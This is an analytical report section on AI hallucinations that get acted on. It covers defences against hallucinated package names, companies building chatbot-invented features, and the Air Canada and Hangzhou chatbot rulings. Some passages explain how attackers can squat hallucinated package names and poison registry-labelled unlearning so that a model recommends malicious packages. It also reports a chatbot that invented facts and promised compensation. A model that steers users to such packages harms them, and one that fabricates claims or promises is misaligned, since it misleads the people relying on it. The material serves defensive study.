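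Raj and Sahu conclude that about half of what these models hallucinate is already on PyPI as squatted names or poor imitations. Their data don't support this, because many of the 90 flags probably came from correct code. The name `pil` accounts for 36 of them. Programs load the image library Pillow with `import PIL`, and the system reads names from import statements as well as install commands. It has a table of libraries whose module and package names differ, but uses it only when PyPI returns "not found", so that an attacker can't get past the classifier by registering a module name. Since PyPI does have a package called `pil`, the system didn't consult the table. Five other flagged names, including `faiss` and `skimage`, are also module names of real libraries, and the six together account for 54 of the 90 flags.

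Raj and Sahu also didn't check every remaining package to see whether it was a squat or a small legitimate project, so their "half" can't be compared with Churilov's finding that people registered 1.1% of invented names within six months. By his rules, none of the 90 would count as invented, because the packages existed before the models named them.

The two features from the PyPI record supplied 82% of the classifier's signal, and a simple rule that flagged packages with neither a listed maintainer nor a GitHub link did as well as the classifier. The rule averaged 0.99 and the classifier 0.98 on a score that penalises both misses and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. But an unregistered name also has no maintainers or link, so a rule can score well on such names even if it is bad at spotting an attacker's package.

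An attacker could add a GitHub link in minutes, and Raj and Sahu did not test the detector against faked records. New legitimate packages, meanwhile, can look suspicious for months. The system ended without a flagged package on 228 of the 300 requests (76%), but a malicious package with a convincing record would also have passed the detector.

### A probability instead of a verdict

Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026), in *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*, built a detector that estimates the probability that a package name is hallucinated. A name missing from PyPI starts at 0.98, and a package registered in the past 180 days with no named author starts at 0.30. A sparse record like the second is weak evidence, so a detector that only accepts or rejects packages must either ignore it or give it too much weight.

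The 0.30 is the researchers' own judgement, and they give it the weight of ten earlier cases, three bad and seven harmless. If people later inspect packages that this rule flagged and find *s* bad and *f* harmless ones, the probability becomes

(3 + s) ÷ (10 + s + f)

One harmless package lowers it to 0.27, and twenty in a row lower it to 0.10.

Hillah and colleagues gave 289 prompts to six models and collected 1,734 code samples. The 1,134 samples from ordinary benchmark tasks contained no invented packages once the researchers had allowed for module names. All 244 samples with invented names came from prompts that asked for niche or made-up libraries.

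Using the PyPI records added ten flags, six for the package `pyzenith` and four for `chartcraft`. The models were repeating both names from the prompts, and both packages may be legitimate young projects. At a probability of 0.30, the detector would only recommend a manual check.

The test counted all ten flags as mistakes because it defined an invented name as one that PyPI lacked. The share of correct flags fell from 95.6% to 91.5% when the detector used the records, while a plain existence check scored 100%. Hillah and colleagues point out that this score is meaningless, since the same lookup produced both the check's results and the answers used to grade them. Measuring how well a defence catches registered names would require inspecting the packages.

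### Restricting the model to an approved list

*PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) prevents a model from writing an unlisted package name. The software checks the model's output for `pip install`. When the model starts on a package name, the software assigns zero probability to any continuation that can't lead to a listed name. If the list contained only `protobuf` and `protego`, a model that had written `prot` could continue only with `obuf` or `ego`.

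PackMonitor allowed five small open models to use only package names from a list of 706,618 on PyPI. The share of invented packages necessarily fell to zero, from between 3.3% and 8.4%, because a name on the list could not count as invented. Responses took 7–28% longer, and scores on a standard coding test did not change. Liu and colleagues state that their guarantee depends on the list being correct and complete.

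If PackMonitor's list includes an attacker's package, the model can still recommend it. PackMonitor could even send more users to such packages, because a model that was about to write an unregistered name must finish with a registered one, which could be a misspelling that a squatter owns. The test did not examine whether the substituted packages were right for the task.

The age of the list therefore matters. A list made before the attacker registered the name will still block it, but will also block every legitimate package published since. Liu and colleagues recommend regular updates, but each update would let in whatever attackers had registered in the meantime. Never updating is hardly practical, since Churilov reports 857,000 names on PyPI in July 2026, about 150,000 more than Liu and colleagues' list contains. A waiting period for new names might be a reasonable compromise, because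 it would give security companies time to find malware, but Liu and colleagues did not test one.

PackMonitor also has gaps unrelated to the list. The tested version covers only `pip install` commands in chat answers, so a model can still put an invented name in a requirements file, which lists the packages a project needs. The tests did not include coding agents either.

### Training a model with the registry's labels

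Another approach is to retrain the model so that it stops producing invented names. Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, call their method *adaptive unlearning*. It repeats four steps:

1. The model answers programming requests and lists the packages that its code needs.
2. Software looks up each name in a saved copy of PyPI's list and labels it valid or invented.
3. Training makes the valid names more likely and the invented ones less likely, while keeping the rest of the model's text close to what it was.
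4. When a request stops producing invented names, or after five rounds, the model rewords it and the process continues.

Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

total loss = 1.00 × L(valid names) + 1.25 × L(invented names) + 1.00 × L(all other text)

L(valid names) falls as the model gives valid names a higher probability, and L(invented names) falls as the model gives invented names a lower probability. Each name's label from step 2 determines which loss applies to it.

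The method reduced the share of invented names from 21.2% to 2.6% in a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters, and from 27.8% to 6.1% in one with 16 billion. The smaller model's average coding score rose slightly, but the larger one's fell from 77.4% to 73.2%. The starting rates were high because Spracklen and colleagues chose 20 training requests that produced many invented names. Their 40 test requests were new wordings of the same 20, so the results are good evidence that the improvement holds when requests are reworded, but not that it extends to other programming tasks.

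A "valid" label means only that the name is registered on PyPI. For one request about a web framework, training suppressed the invented names `wsgi` and `asgi` and promoted `uvicorn` and `wsgiref`. `wsgiref` comes with Python, so nobody needs to install it.

An attacker can exploit this by registering an invented name before the developers save their copy of PyPI's list. The lookup then labels the name valid. This moves the name from the second loss to the first, so training makes the model recommend it more often. Spracklen and colleagues warn that nothing in the process would reveal the error, because the labels don't distinguish an attacker's package from a legitimate one. They list this attack as a limitation and did not test it.

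This would be a clear case of the feedback that the theory of performative prediction describes. A model's false answer would lead someone to register a package, the registration would change the training data, and retraining would make the model give the answer more often. The developers' measured hallucination rate could fall at the same time, because the name would no longer count as invented.

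Spracklen and colleagues advise developers to audit the saved list for such registrations. To do this, developers would have to recognise malicious packages, which the detectors described above can't yet do reliably. An older list would leave out recent attacks, but training with it would also suppress the names of legitimate new packages. Few labels would be wrong if registrations stayed as rare as Churilov found, though an attacker might need only one name that the model often produces.

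### Blocking names at the registry

Registries can stop an attack earlier by refusing to register a name. PyPI prohibits a list of names and treats spellings that differ only in capital letters, hyphens, underscores or dots as the same name. These rules still left 41 of Churilov's Python names open to registration, and Socket found that outsiders could register 12 of the 18 npm names on his list.

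npm replaces malware with placeholders called security holding packages, which also keep attackers out. But their names pass an existence check, and a user who follows the model's advice will install an empty package without an error. If PyPI has prohibited the name, the install fails and the user learns that something is wrong. A placeholder therefore makes the model's claim partly true, which prohibition avoids. Researchers who reserve names by uploading empty packages, as Eriksen did, create the same problem.

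Registries could easily block in advance the 104 names that all five of Churilov's models invented. Those names account for 42% of the invented mentions. Covering the rest would mean blocking another 2,178 names, and other models or questions would produce far more, as the 205,474 names in the 2024 study suggest.

Even a list that long would be small compared with the roughly five million names already on the two registries. The bigger problem would be that programmers could no longer use many sensible names for real projects. Blocking only the names that several models share and that come up often would give most of the available protection while taking very few sensible names away from programmers.

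Registries would probably have time to block invented names. People registered 24 of the names that Churilov had not published, the first of them 13 days after 30 April 2026 and the median 89 days after. A registry that blocked these names within a month of his tests would have acted before most of the registrants, but it would have missed any name that someone registered between a model's release and the tests.

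Churilov found it difficult to report the names to npm because its security mailbox no longer accepted outside reports and its support portal redirected them to a bug bounty programme unsuited to academic disclosures.

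## Case reports of companies that did or did not build what a chatbot described

A feature invented by a chatbot usually becomes real only if the company that owns the product builds it, whereas anyone can register an invented package name for free. Insiders at two software companies, Soundslice and Instant, have described building such features. Their accounts are the best evidence of why a company would do so.

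### How Soundslice traced the failed uploads

Soundslice's scanner turns photographs of sheet music into music that users can play back and edit. Holovaty watches its error logs to see which images scan badly. In the months before July 2025, he began to find screenshots of ChatGPT conversations that contained ASCII tablature, which represents guitar music with ordinary keyboard characters. Each line stands for a string, and a number on the line shows where to press it.

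404 Media's *ChatGPT Hallucinated a Feature, Forcing Human Developers to Add It* reports that the scanner couldn't read tablature in this form and that Soundslice had never advertised that it could. Holovaty told 404 Media, according to PC Gamer's *'Gaslight-driven development'*, that about 5–10 of these images arrived each day for a month or two. That is roughly 150 to 600 uploads in total. The images puzzled him for weeks, until he tried ChatGPT himself and got instructions to create a Soundslice account and import the tablature to hear it.

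The number of uploads is a poor guide to how many people received the false answer. Many of those people probably never opened an account, and others may have left after finding no import button. One person could also have uploaded several images.

### Why Soundslice built the importer

In TechCrunch's *ChatGPT hallucinated about music app Soundslice so often*, Holovaty described the main harm as reputational, because new users arrived expecting something that Soundslice didn't do. The screenshots were too few to strain the company's storage or bandwidth.

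He told 404 Media that the company had considered three responses. It could ignore the problem, but users would stay frustrated for reasons it couldn't control. It could put up banners to tell users that the feature didn't exist, which he thought excessive because every visitor would see a correction meant for a few people a day. Or it could "just spend a few hours" and build the feature.

If "a few hours" meant four, building the importer took between 24 seconds and about a minute and a half for each failed upload received by then. It was probably this quick because Soundslice already had most of the parts. Soundslice's *Importing notation files* lists four other accepted formats, including those of the guitar programs Guitar Pro, PowerTab and TuxGuitar. The new importer mainly had to convert text into a form the existing player and editor could use.

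Simon Willison, who linked to Holovaty's post on his blog, thought that building the feature was easier than convincing OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from hallucinating it.

### How much of the claim came true

A Soundslice user can now paste ASCII tablature into a text box, and the site will play it and write it out in standard notation. The result is often only a rough version of the music. The importer handles four of the 13 aspects of notation listed on Soundslice's help page: barlines, slides, vibrato, and hammer-ons and pull-offs (notes that a guitarist sounds with the fretting hand). It ignores bends, harmonics, chord names and lyrics.

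The importer also fills in missing information with fixed assumptions. It turns every note into a quarter note, which loses the rhythm, and it puts all music in 4/4 time, even waltzes. It assumes standard tuning, so tablature for a guitar with a lowered string will play some wrong pitches until the user changes the setting.

The rhythm problem comes from the format, which doesn't specify how long notes last. No importer could reliably recover the rhythm from such text, so a user who expected to hear the song as it should sound would still be disappointed. Soundslice describes the import as a first step and says users will probably need to clean up the music in its editor.

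Accounts differ on whether uploading a screenshot now works. TechCrunch reports that ChatGPT told people to upload an image of the chat, and that Holovaty considered building the feature into the scanner. But his own post describes a separate importer and new wording in the scanner that tells people about it, and the help page explains only how to paste text. Soundslice now lets these users hear their tablature, but they probably still have to copy it out of the chat as text, which may not be the method ChatGPT described.

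### Whether Soundslice would have built it anyway

Holovaty wrote that the importer had been near the bottom of his list of software he expected to write in 2025. TechCrunch reported that he had never even considered supporting the format. On either account, the company had no plan to build it that year. The case therefore passes Biggs's test, because the importer would probably not have existed in 2025 without ChatGPT's answers.

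Soundslice might have added ASCII tablature import later anyway, perhaps by copying its competitors, because the feature is not unusual. Guitar Pro 8, another notation program, also has it. ChatGPT may have credited Soundslice with a feature that is common in notation programs.

Holovaty said the decision met market demand, but the demand was unusual because, in many of the screenshots, ChatGPT had written the tablature as well as the advice to take it to Soundslice. The users wanted to hear this music and might otherwise never have looked for a tablature importer. Much of the demand could disappear if a later version of ChatGPT played the music itself or recommended another site. Holovaty has not published figures on how many people use the importer or whether any became paying customers, so outsiders cannot tell how much the company gained.

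He was also unsure whether he had done the right thing. He was happy to add a useful tool but felt that the company had been forced into it, and he asked whether anyone should develop features in response to misinformation.

TechCrunch reported that several programmers online saw nothing new in the situation. They compared ChatGPT to an overeager salesperson who promises customers a feature that the developers then have to deliver. Holovaty called the comparison apt. It fits the developers' position well, but a company can tell its salespeople to stop making such promises, and it usually gets a sale in return for the extra work. Soundslice could not make ChatGPT stop, and most of the people who uploaded screenshots had presumably paid nothing.

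The best argument for building the feature is that users benefit from it wherever the idea came from. But every feature needs maintenance, and a small company that spends a few hours on each invented feature could end up with a product shaped by a model's errors instead of by what the company thinks musicians need. The first argument seems stronger for a single feature that took a few hours, but it would weaken if ChatGPT began inventing a new feature every month.

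### Instant: a command that models kept writing

*Gaslight-driven development*, by Nikita Prokopov, describes a smaller change at Instant, which makes a database for web and mobile apps. To gaslight someone is to make them doubt what they know. 404 Media and PC Gamer also used the phrase "gaslight-driven development" for the Soundslice case.

Programmers store data in Instant by writing commands in their code. They used one command, `update`, both to add a new record and to change an existing one. Models kept writing `create` when they wanted to add a record:

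| | Command to add a goal called "eat" |
|---|---|
| What Instant supported | `db.tx.goals[id()].update({ title: 'eat' })` |
| What models tended to write | `db.tx.goals[id()].create({ title: 'eat' })` |

AI models wrote code for Instant that used a `create` command, which didn't exist. The code implied that it did, though no model stated this in words. Instant has since added the command, and Niki, who writes about Instant as "we", gives the models' behaviour as the reason. He doesn't say which models wrote the command or how often.

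The mistake was easy to make. In an older version of its documentation page *Writing data*, Instant told programmers to use "the `update` action to create entities" (Instant calls records "entities"). Anyone who didn't know Instant's name for this action would naturally try `create`.

The current version of the page presents `create` as the way to add records. But `update` still adds a record if none exists, so programmers didn't have to change their old code. Several examples on the same page use `update` this way. Instant could already add records, and lacked only the name that the models used. Adding a name probably takes even less work than the few hours Soundslice spent, though Niki doesn't say how much it took.

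Instant also had a strong commercial reason to build what the model described. It advertises itself as "The best database for AI-coded apps", and its customers may rely on a model to write most of their code. If that code fails, they are unlikely to care that the model got the command wrong, and may switch to a database the model handles better.

### What a model's mistakes can tell a company

Niki argues that these mistakes are useful. Models have learned from the commands of a great many other products, so they tend to suggest the most obvious command, which most developers would also think of first. Developers who guess wrong usually blame themselves, read the documentation and fix their code, so the company may never learn they had trouble. With ChatGPT, a company can see its product as a newcomer would at any time.

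If he is right, ChatGPT and other models played a different part at Instant than at Soundslice, where users arrived with tablature because of ChatGPT. Human newcomers to Instant may have been trying `create` for years, for the same reason as the models rather than because of them. The models could still have caused the change to the product, because their mistakes reached people who could make it.

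Niki adds that the method fails for anything new and unique, because models won't understand it. He doesn't think this matters much, since few products are unique and commands may be the wrong place for a company to be clever.

An unusual design can have a purpose, so changing it to match a model's suggestion may be hasty. Instant's `update` spares programmers from checking whether a record already exists before they save it. A model trained mostly on code with separate commands for adding and changing records will suggest separate commands, whether or not the combined one is better. Instant could keep both, but a company that replaced its own design each time a model suggested a different one would move towards whatever was most common in the model's training text.

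Different models may also use different names for the same command. If one used `create`, another `insert` and a third `add`, supporting all three would make the product harder to learn and document. A company could give several models the same task many times and consider only the names that recur. Even then, a familiar name helps only if the command does what people expect. If `create` fails on an existing record in other databases but silently overwrites it in a new product, programmers could lose data.

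### Claims that nobody made true

Everyone who uploaded a screenshot before Soundslice built its importer acted on a claim that was still false. Some other claims have stayed false for much longer, even when people acted on them or several models repeated them.

People widely copied the instructions for running `react-codeshift`, but nobody had built the tool by the time Eriksen registered the name. Any programmer could have built it, but no company's reputation depended on it, and the low download count suggests that few people or agents were trying to use it.

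Only the Ember organisation can publish the four `@ember/` packages that all of Churilov's models invented, and at least three of them still didn't exist in November 2026. Ember could upload them for free, but would then have to maintain them alongside its main package. It may not know about the problem, because a failed install produces an error on the user's computer and a failed lookup at npm, and neither necessarily reaches Ember. Nothing in Churilov's account indicates that Ember considered publishing them and decided not to.

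Hugging Face couldn't make the models' claim about `huggingface-cli` true by registering the package name, because Lanyado had already taken it for his empty package. The company later changed its command to `hf`, which prevents the same kind of mistake but didn't make the original claim true. The change may have had nothing to do with models.

### When a company is likely to comply

| Claim | Who could make it true | Cost | Visible demand | Benefit to the company | Result |
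|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soundslice imports ASCII tablature | Soundslice | A few hours | 5–10 uploads a day | Fewer disappointed new users | Mostly true |
| Instant has a `create` command | Instant | Probably small | Models' faulty code | Works better with AI-written code | True |
| Ember's modules are separate packages | Ember | Extra packages to maintain | Possibly none | Fewer failed installs | At least three of four packages missing |
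| `huggingface-cli` contains Hugging Face's tool | Whoever held the name | Probably small | Mostly hidden from Hugging Face before Lanyado's report | Fewer misdirected users | Package exists, contents wrong |
| `react-codeshift` updates React code | Anyone, until Eriksen took the name | Writing a new tool | Very little | No company involved | Package exists, contents wrong |

In both cases where a company built what a chatbot described, it had the power to act, the work was cheap, the mistakes were visible and users' frustration threatened its business. For each of the other claims, at least one of these conditions was missing. This pattern is plausible, but both successful cases met all four conditions, so they can't show which one matters most.

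Cost is the easiest factor to reason about. Suppose ChatGPT had instead claimed that Soundslice could turn a recording of an orchestra into a full score. The same 5–10 disappointed users a day would hardly have justified months of work, and the company would probably have put up a banner or ignored them. A more expensive feature would need more demand to justify it, as in the earlier invented example, where the company built the missing feature only if attempts reached five a day.

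The decision also depends on whether the company pays once or repeatedly. Soundslice could write one importer and use it for every later visitor, whereas a more generous refund rule costs an airline money each time a passenger uses it. An airline that controls the chatbot, as Air Canada did, can also correct the answer instead of changing the rule. Soundslice and Instant could not correct the models directly, which made changing their own products more attractive.

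### Why these cases can't show how common this is

Several news outlets covered the Soundslice case, but they all relied on Holovaty's account. 404 Media and TechCrunch interviewed him, and PC Gamer quoted the 404 Media interview. The AI Incident Database's entry lists only one report, Holovaty's own post. He is the right person to explain why the company built the importer, and his post includes images of an upload and of ChatGPT's answer. But no outsider has published a check of the logs or the number of screenshots. For Instant, the only evidence that models prompted the change is a brief passage in Niki's essay.

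A case becomes public only after several things have happened, and the number of public cases is roughly

companies that models make false claims about × share that notice × share that comply × share that say why

Very different rates of compliance can produce the same number of public cases. Suppose 1,000 companies notice that models have made false claims about them. If 1% comply and 20% of those explain why, there will be two public cases. There will also be two if 40% comply, forty times as many, but only 0.5% of those explain why.

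Soundslice was unusually likely to notice that a chatbot was misleading its users. Its founder reads the error logs himself, and its scanner accepts images, so users uploaded pictures of the conversations that had misled them. If they had instead typed the tablature into an email and asked why it wouldn't import, the request would have looked like an ordinary suggestion, and if they had just left, Soundslice would have seen no sign of the problem.

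Soundslice was also unusual in explaining publicly why it built the feature. Its own list of new features for 1 August includes the ASCII tablature importer but doesn't mention ChatGPT, so someone who read only that list would have no reason to suspect a hallucination was involved. Similar cases could easily go unnoticed in other companies' release notes. Holovaty was well known among programmers as one of the creators of Django, a popular tool for building websites in Python, which probably helped his post reach the press.

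Public accounts probably overstate how often companies build a feature after noticing that a chatbot invented it. Companies that refuse have less to write about, since telling customers that a feature doesn't exist is normal support work. The accounts may still understate the total number of features that began as hallucinations, because so few companies explain where a feature came from. Holovaty believed his was the first such case, but he couldn't have known about cases that companies didn't disclose.

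A better estimate would start from the models' claims instead of the companies' stories. Researchers could ask several models about the features of a few hundred products, record the false answers, and check a year later which of those features existed. Because companies add obvious features all the time, the researchers would also need a comparison group of missing features that were equally plausible but that the models had not claimed. If companies built the claimed features more often than the comparison features, researchers could ask them why. A survey of randomly chosen product teams would be quicker and would include companies that refused to build what a chatbot described, though it would miss those that never learned why users were asking for something they didn't sell.

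## The tribunal ruling on Air Canada's chatbot

Unlike Soundslice and Instant, which chose to build what models had described, Air Canada refused to honour what its chatbot had told a customer. In February 2024, the Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay. A ruling could in principle make a chatbot's false statement true against the company's will, but this one only compensated the customer.

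### From the chat to the refusal

Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. The chatbot replied that passengers could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. The words "bereavement fares" in its reply linked to the airline's page on the subject, which ruled out requests made after travel.

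Moffatt also phoned the airline that day to ask about the discount, and an employee said each flight would cost about $380 (all amounts are in Canadian dollars). There is no evidence that the employee explained when a passenger had to apply for the discount. Moffatt bought a one-way ticket to Toronto for $794.98 and, on 16 November, a ticket home for $845.38.

Moffatt applied for the refund on 17 November and emailed the airline about it over the next few months. On 5 February 2023 Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Three days later a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed out the link to the correct page. The airline still didn't pay, so Moffatt claimed $880 at the tribunal.

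Moffatt applied for the refund the day before flying home, before using the second ticket. Rivers did not discuss whether the two one-way tickets counted as separate trips. If they did, the airline's real rule might have allowed a refund on the second. But Air Canada argued that Moffatt had not followed the proper procedure, so the application may have failed for another reason.

### How Moffatt proved negligent misrepresentation

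Moffatt had no lawyer and did not name a legal ground for the claim. Rivers treated it as negligent misrepresentation, which requires a claimant to prove five things on the balance of probabilities, meaning that each is more likely than not:

1. The company owed the customer a duty of care. Rivers found that Air Canada did, because it was selling Moffatt a service.
2. The company's statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading. The chatbot had described a refund that the airline's policy excluded.
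3. The company made the statement negligently. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to ensure that its chatbot was accurate.
4. The customer reasonably relied on the statement. Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the website was right and another wrong.
5. Relying on it caused a loss. Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at the full fare.

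Rivers gave the least reasoning for the finding of negligence. A company can give an inaccurate answer without being negligent, and Rivers did not describe what reasonable care would have involved. Sookman, a Canadian technology lawyer, calls this omission unfortunate. He suggests that Air Canada could have explained how it trained and tested the chatbot, and argued that the answer was wrong but not negligent. The airline gave the tribunal no such evidence.

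### Why the airline's arguments failed

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

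The phrase "separate legal entity" was Rivers's interpretation of Air Canada's argument, though later accounts, including McMillan's *A Word of Caution*, attribute it to the airline. The argument he recorded was broader, since it would also have freed the airline from responsibility for what its human staff told customers.

The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on another page of its website. Rivers replied that Air Canada had not explained why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should check one part of the site against another. Air Canada's argument was stronger than this reply suggests, because the chatbot's answer linked to that page. But someone who has just received a clear answer has little reason to look for a page that contradicts it, and the link did not lead Rivers to reduce the award.

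Finally, the airline relied on the contract terms in its Domestic Tariff. It described these terms but did not submit them, so Rivers found that it had not proved a contractual defence. He therefore did not decide whether such terms could defeat a claim like Moffatt's, and an airline that submitted its tariff might do better.

### How Rivers calculated the award

Rivers compared what Moffatt had paid with what the flights would have cost at $380 each plus charges and taxes. Air Canada was in the best position to know the bereavement fare but offered no other figure, so Rivers inferred that any evidence the airline had would not have helped its case. His calculation contains two $10 errors.

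| | Rivers's figure | Sum of the amounts he listed |
|---|---|---|
| Paid for both flights | $1,630.36 | $794.98 + $845.38 = $1,640.36 |
| Due for the flight to Toronto | $474.23 | $380 + $62.12 + $22.11 = $464.23 |
| Due for the flight home | $505.25 | $380 + $67.12 + $58.13 = $505.25 |
| Due for both flights | $979.48 | $969.48 |
| Damages | $650.88 | $670.88 |

Both errors favoured the airline, so the award was apparently $20 too low. Moffatt had submitted the correct total for the tickets, but Rivers changed it to the wrong one.

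He added $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees, for a total of $812.02. Air Canada wanted to deduct a $200 coupon it had offered as a goodwill gesture, but Moffatt said they had not accepted it, and the airline had no evidence that they had.

### Neither an enforced policy nor a proven hallucination

The tribunal did not order Air Canada to uphold a policy fabricated by its chatbot, and an AI system may not have fabricated anything. Many people remember the case otherwise, and *Air Canada chatbot error shows liability implications of AI* (DiSabatino, 2024) states that the airline was "ordered to uphold a policy fabricated by its AI customer chatbot".

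The Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered Air Canada only to pay Moffatt, and it probably could not have made the airline change its refund policy if Moffatt had asked. In *Obermann v. Spring Financial Inc* (2025), a customer wanted the same tribunal to make a lender change its cancellation process. Tribunal member Peter Mennie refused to consider the request because the tribunal can order a party to do something only in limited circumstances.

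Air Canada's chatbot probably didn't use a generative language model. Moffatt used it on 11 November 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. Language models already existed, so the date isn't proof, but few companies had connected them to customer service by then. The best direct evidence is in *Proving AI's misrepresentations*, an article in the Canadian Bar Association's National Magazine. It quotes an Air Canada spokesperson as saying that the chatbot was "developed before generative AI capabilities … became available".

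National Magazine concludes that the chatbot was not AI-driven, which goes further than the quotation. Older AI systems could recognise a customer's question and select an answer that a person had written, without generating text. The airline also made its statement outside the tribunal, where nobody could test it.

Some evidence seems to point the other way. Yao, in *Air Canada Held Responsible for Chatbot’s Hallucinations*, cites a 2023 interview in which the airline's chief information officer, Mel Crocker, discussed its spending on AI chatbots. But Yao dates the chatbot's launch to "last summer", apparently the summer of 2023, which is too late for Moffatt to have used it. Crocker may have been discussing a later system.

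A person therefore most likely wrote the 90-day rule, perhaps by mistake or under an earlier policy that the airline forgot to remove from the chatbot. That would make it an ordinary website error, not a hallucination. The ruling still matters for hallucinations because Rivers's reasoning did not depend on how the chatbot produced its answer. However, Sookman notes that if the chatbot was a conventional program, the case only confirms old law and offers little guidance on how courts will treat generative AI.

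### What contract, estoppel and misrepresentation would each make true

A company may be liable for a false statement on several legal grounds, including negligent misrepresentation. The other grounds could have brought Moffatt closer to being covered by the refund rule that the chatbot described.

| Legal route | Status of the 90-day rule | What it offers the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | True for this customer's tickets | A right to the promised refund |
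| Estoppel | Still false, but the airline cannot use its real rule against this customer | Usually a defence, not a payment |
| Negligent misrepresentation | Still false | Compensation for the loss |

If the 90-day rule had been a term of the ticket contract, Air Canada would have owed Moffatt the refund, and the chatbot's statement would have been true for Moffatt but not for other passengers. The main obstacle is that the airline may not have authorised the chatbot to set refund terms, and Austin also required authority for a performative utterance to work. But under the principle of *apparent authority*, the law can hold a business to what an agent agrees to if the business made the agent appear authorised.

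*The Bot Gave Away the Store* discusses how this principle might apply to a shop's customer-service chatbot that offered an 80% discount and generated a coupon code. The shop's system rejected the code, so the customer paid a deposit on a large order and wrote the code in the comments. The owner refunded the deposit and cancelled the order, so no court had to decide whether the discount was binding. An extreme discount is a weak case for apparent authority because a reasonable customer might suspect a mistake, whereas a 90-day limit for refund applications sounds much more normal.

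Courts have enforced contracts made by older computer systems. Sookman cites a US appeal court's 1972 decision in *State Farm v. Bockhorst*, which held an insurer to a policy renewal that its computer had issued. In that case, the computer's output became true because it gave the customer a valid policy. MME (2026), a Swiss law firm, says a chatbot's wrong statements about products or prices could create contractual obligations.

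*Estoppel* bars a party from denying what it led someone else to rely on. If the tribunal had applied it, Air Canada would have kept its real rule but could not have used it against Moffatt, so the tribunal would have treated the false rule as true in this one dispute. Canadian courts generally treat estoppel based on a promise as a defence, not a ground for suing. Estoppel would have fit better if Air Canada had paid the refund and then demanded the money back.

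The amount of damages can also differ. Contract damages are meant to put customers where they would be if the company had kept its promise, and misrepresentation damages where they would be if it had never made the false statement. The two amounts were probably about the same for Moffatt, who could presumably have asked for the reduced fare before flying and paid the same $380 each way if the chatbot had given the correct rule.

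If Moffatt would otherwise have stayed at home, the loss would be the full cost of the tickets minus what the trip was worth to Moffatt. That is harder to calculate, because there is no obvious way to put a dollar value on a trip made after a grandmother's death. Rivers avoided the problem by treating $380 as the fare's market value.

### How much weight the ruling carries

The Civil Resolution Tribunal handles most small claims of up to $5,000 in British Columbia, and its decisions do not bind later cases. In *Blades v. WestJet Airlines Ltd* (2025), a dispute over flight delays, tribunal member Peter Nyhuus noted that an earlier tribunal decision did not bind him. In a message to other private-law scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called the Air Canada ruling "a low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis. In Pinsent Masons' *Air Canada chatbot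 case highlights AI liability risks*, Meghan Higgins, a lawyer at the firm, similarly regards the ruling as affecting only that dispute.

A higher court would probably agree with Rivers that a company is responsible for the information on its website, because courts had long applied that principle to automated systems. It might well disagree about negligence or reasonable reliance if the company presented better evidence. As far as Sookman could tell, Air Canada did not rely on any disclaimer, and a warning that the chatbot makes mistakes could make it less reasonable for a customer to trust its answer.

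The case also did not address who pays when a company buys its chatbot from a supplier. Meghan Bridges, a litigation lawyer, told National Magazine that it was unclear whether an AI developer owes any duty to a customer who never bought its product. Lucia Dorian of Pinsent Masons expects courts to place the risk at first on the company using the chatbot, especially when the other party is a consumer. That company may then try to recover the money from its supplier.

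A future passenger might not need to prove negligence. British Columbia's consumer-protection law prohibits statements that could mislead a consumer, and the supplier has to prove that it did not break this rule. In *Obermann*, a Civil Resolution Tribunal case about a loan agreement, Mennie used the law against the lender, which had produced no screenshots of its website to show what applicants saw. Whether the same law covers an airline's chatbot remains untested.

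It was also unclear for a time which airline disputes the tribunal could hear. The province's Supreme Court ruled in October 2025 that claims over delays, cancellations and denied boarding belonged to the federal transport regulator. The Court of Appeal disagreed in August 2026, according to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *BC Court of Appeal Decision on the CRT’s Jurisdiction Over Flight-related Disputes* (2026).

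### Decisions and rules in 2025 and 2026

No later Canadian ruling seems to address a company's liability for its chatbot's statements, although small-claims decisions are easy to miss. Courts in China and Germany have ruled on related disputes, but none of the rulings below made the chatbot's statement true.

The Chinese case concerned an actual hallucination. In 2025 a man asked a general-purpose chatbot about university admissions, and it invented a campus. It repeatedly stated that the campus existed, then promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan. The chatbot had helped to cause the lawsuit it suggested, but its promise of compensation did not come true.

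CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), an account by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, gives the court's reasons for dismissing the claim in December 2025. The court held that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot itself make a binding promise. The system was not the provider's agent either, and there was no evidence that the provider had used it to offer compensation. The court added that the user could not reasonably treat such uncertain output as a commitment. Sixth Tone also reports that the court found the developer had not authorised the system to make commitments on its behalf.

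The provider also defended itself against the negligence claim much as Sookman suggested Air Canada might have. It had displayed prominent warnings, and it gave evidence of its measures to make answers more reliable. The court accepted that this was reasonable care and found that the user had suffered no actual harm. Liang concludes in *Hangzhou AI hallucination case* that hallucinated promises do not bind AI providers in China, but providers still need to warn users clearly.

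Rivers and the Hangzhou court both rejected the idea that a chatbot is a legal person. This left Air Canada responsible for misleading information but helped the Chinese provider avoid being held to its chatbot's promise. The results are compatible because the legal questions and facts differed. Air Canada's chatbot was there to inform customers about the airline's own services, and Moffatt had lost money by believing it. If ChatGPT had invented the same refund rule, Moffatt would have had a much weaker claim against Air Canada, because the airline would not have made the statement.

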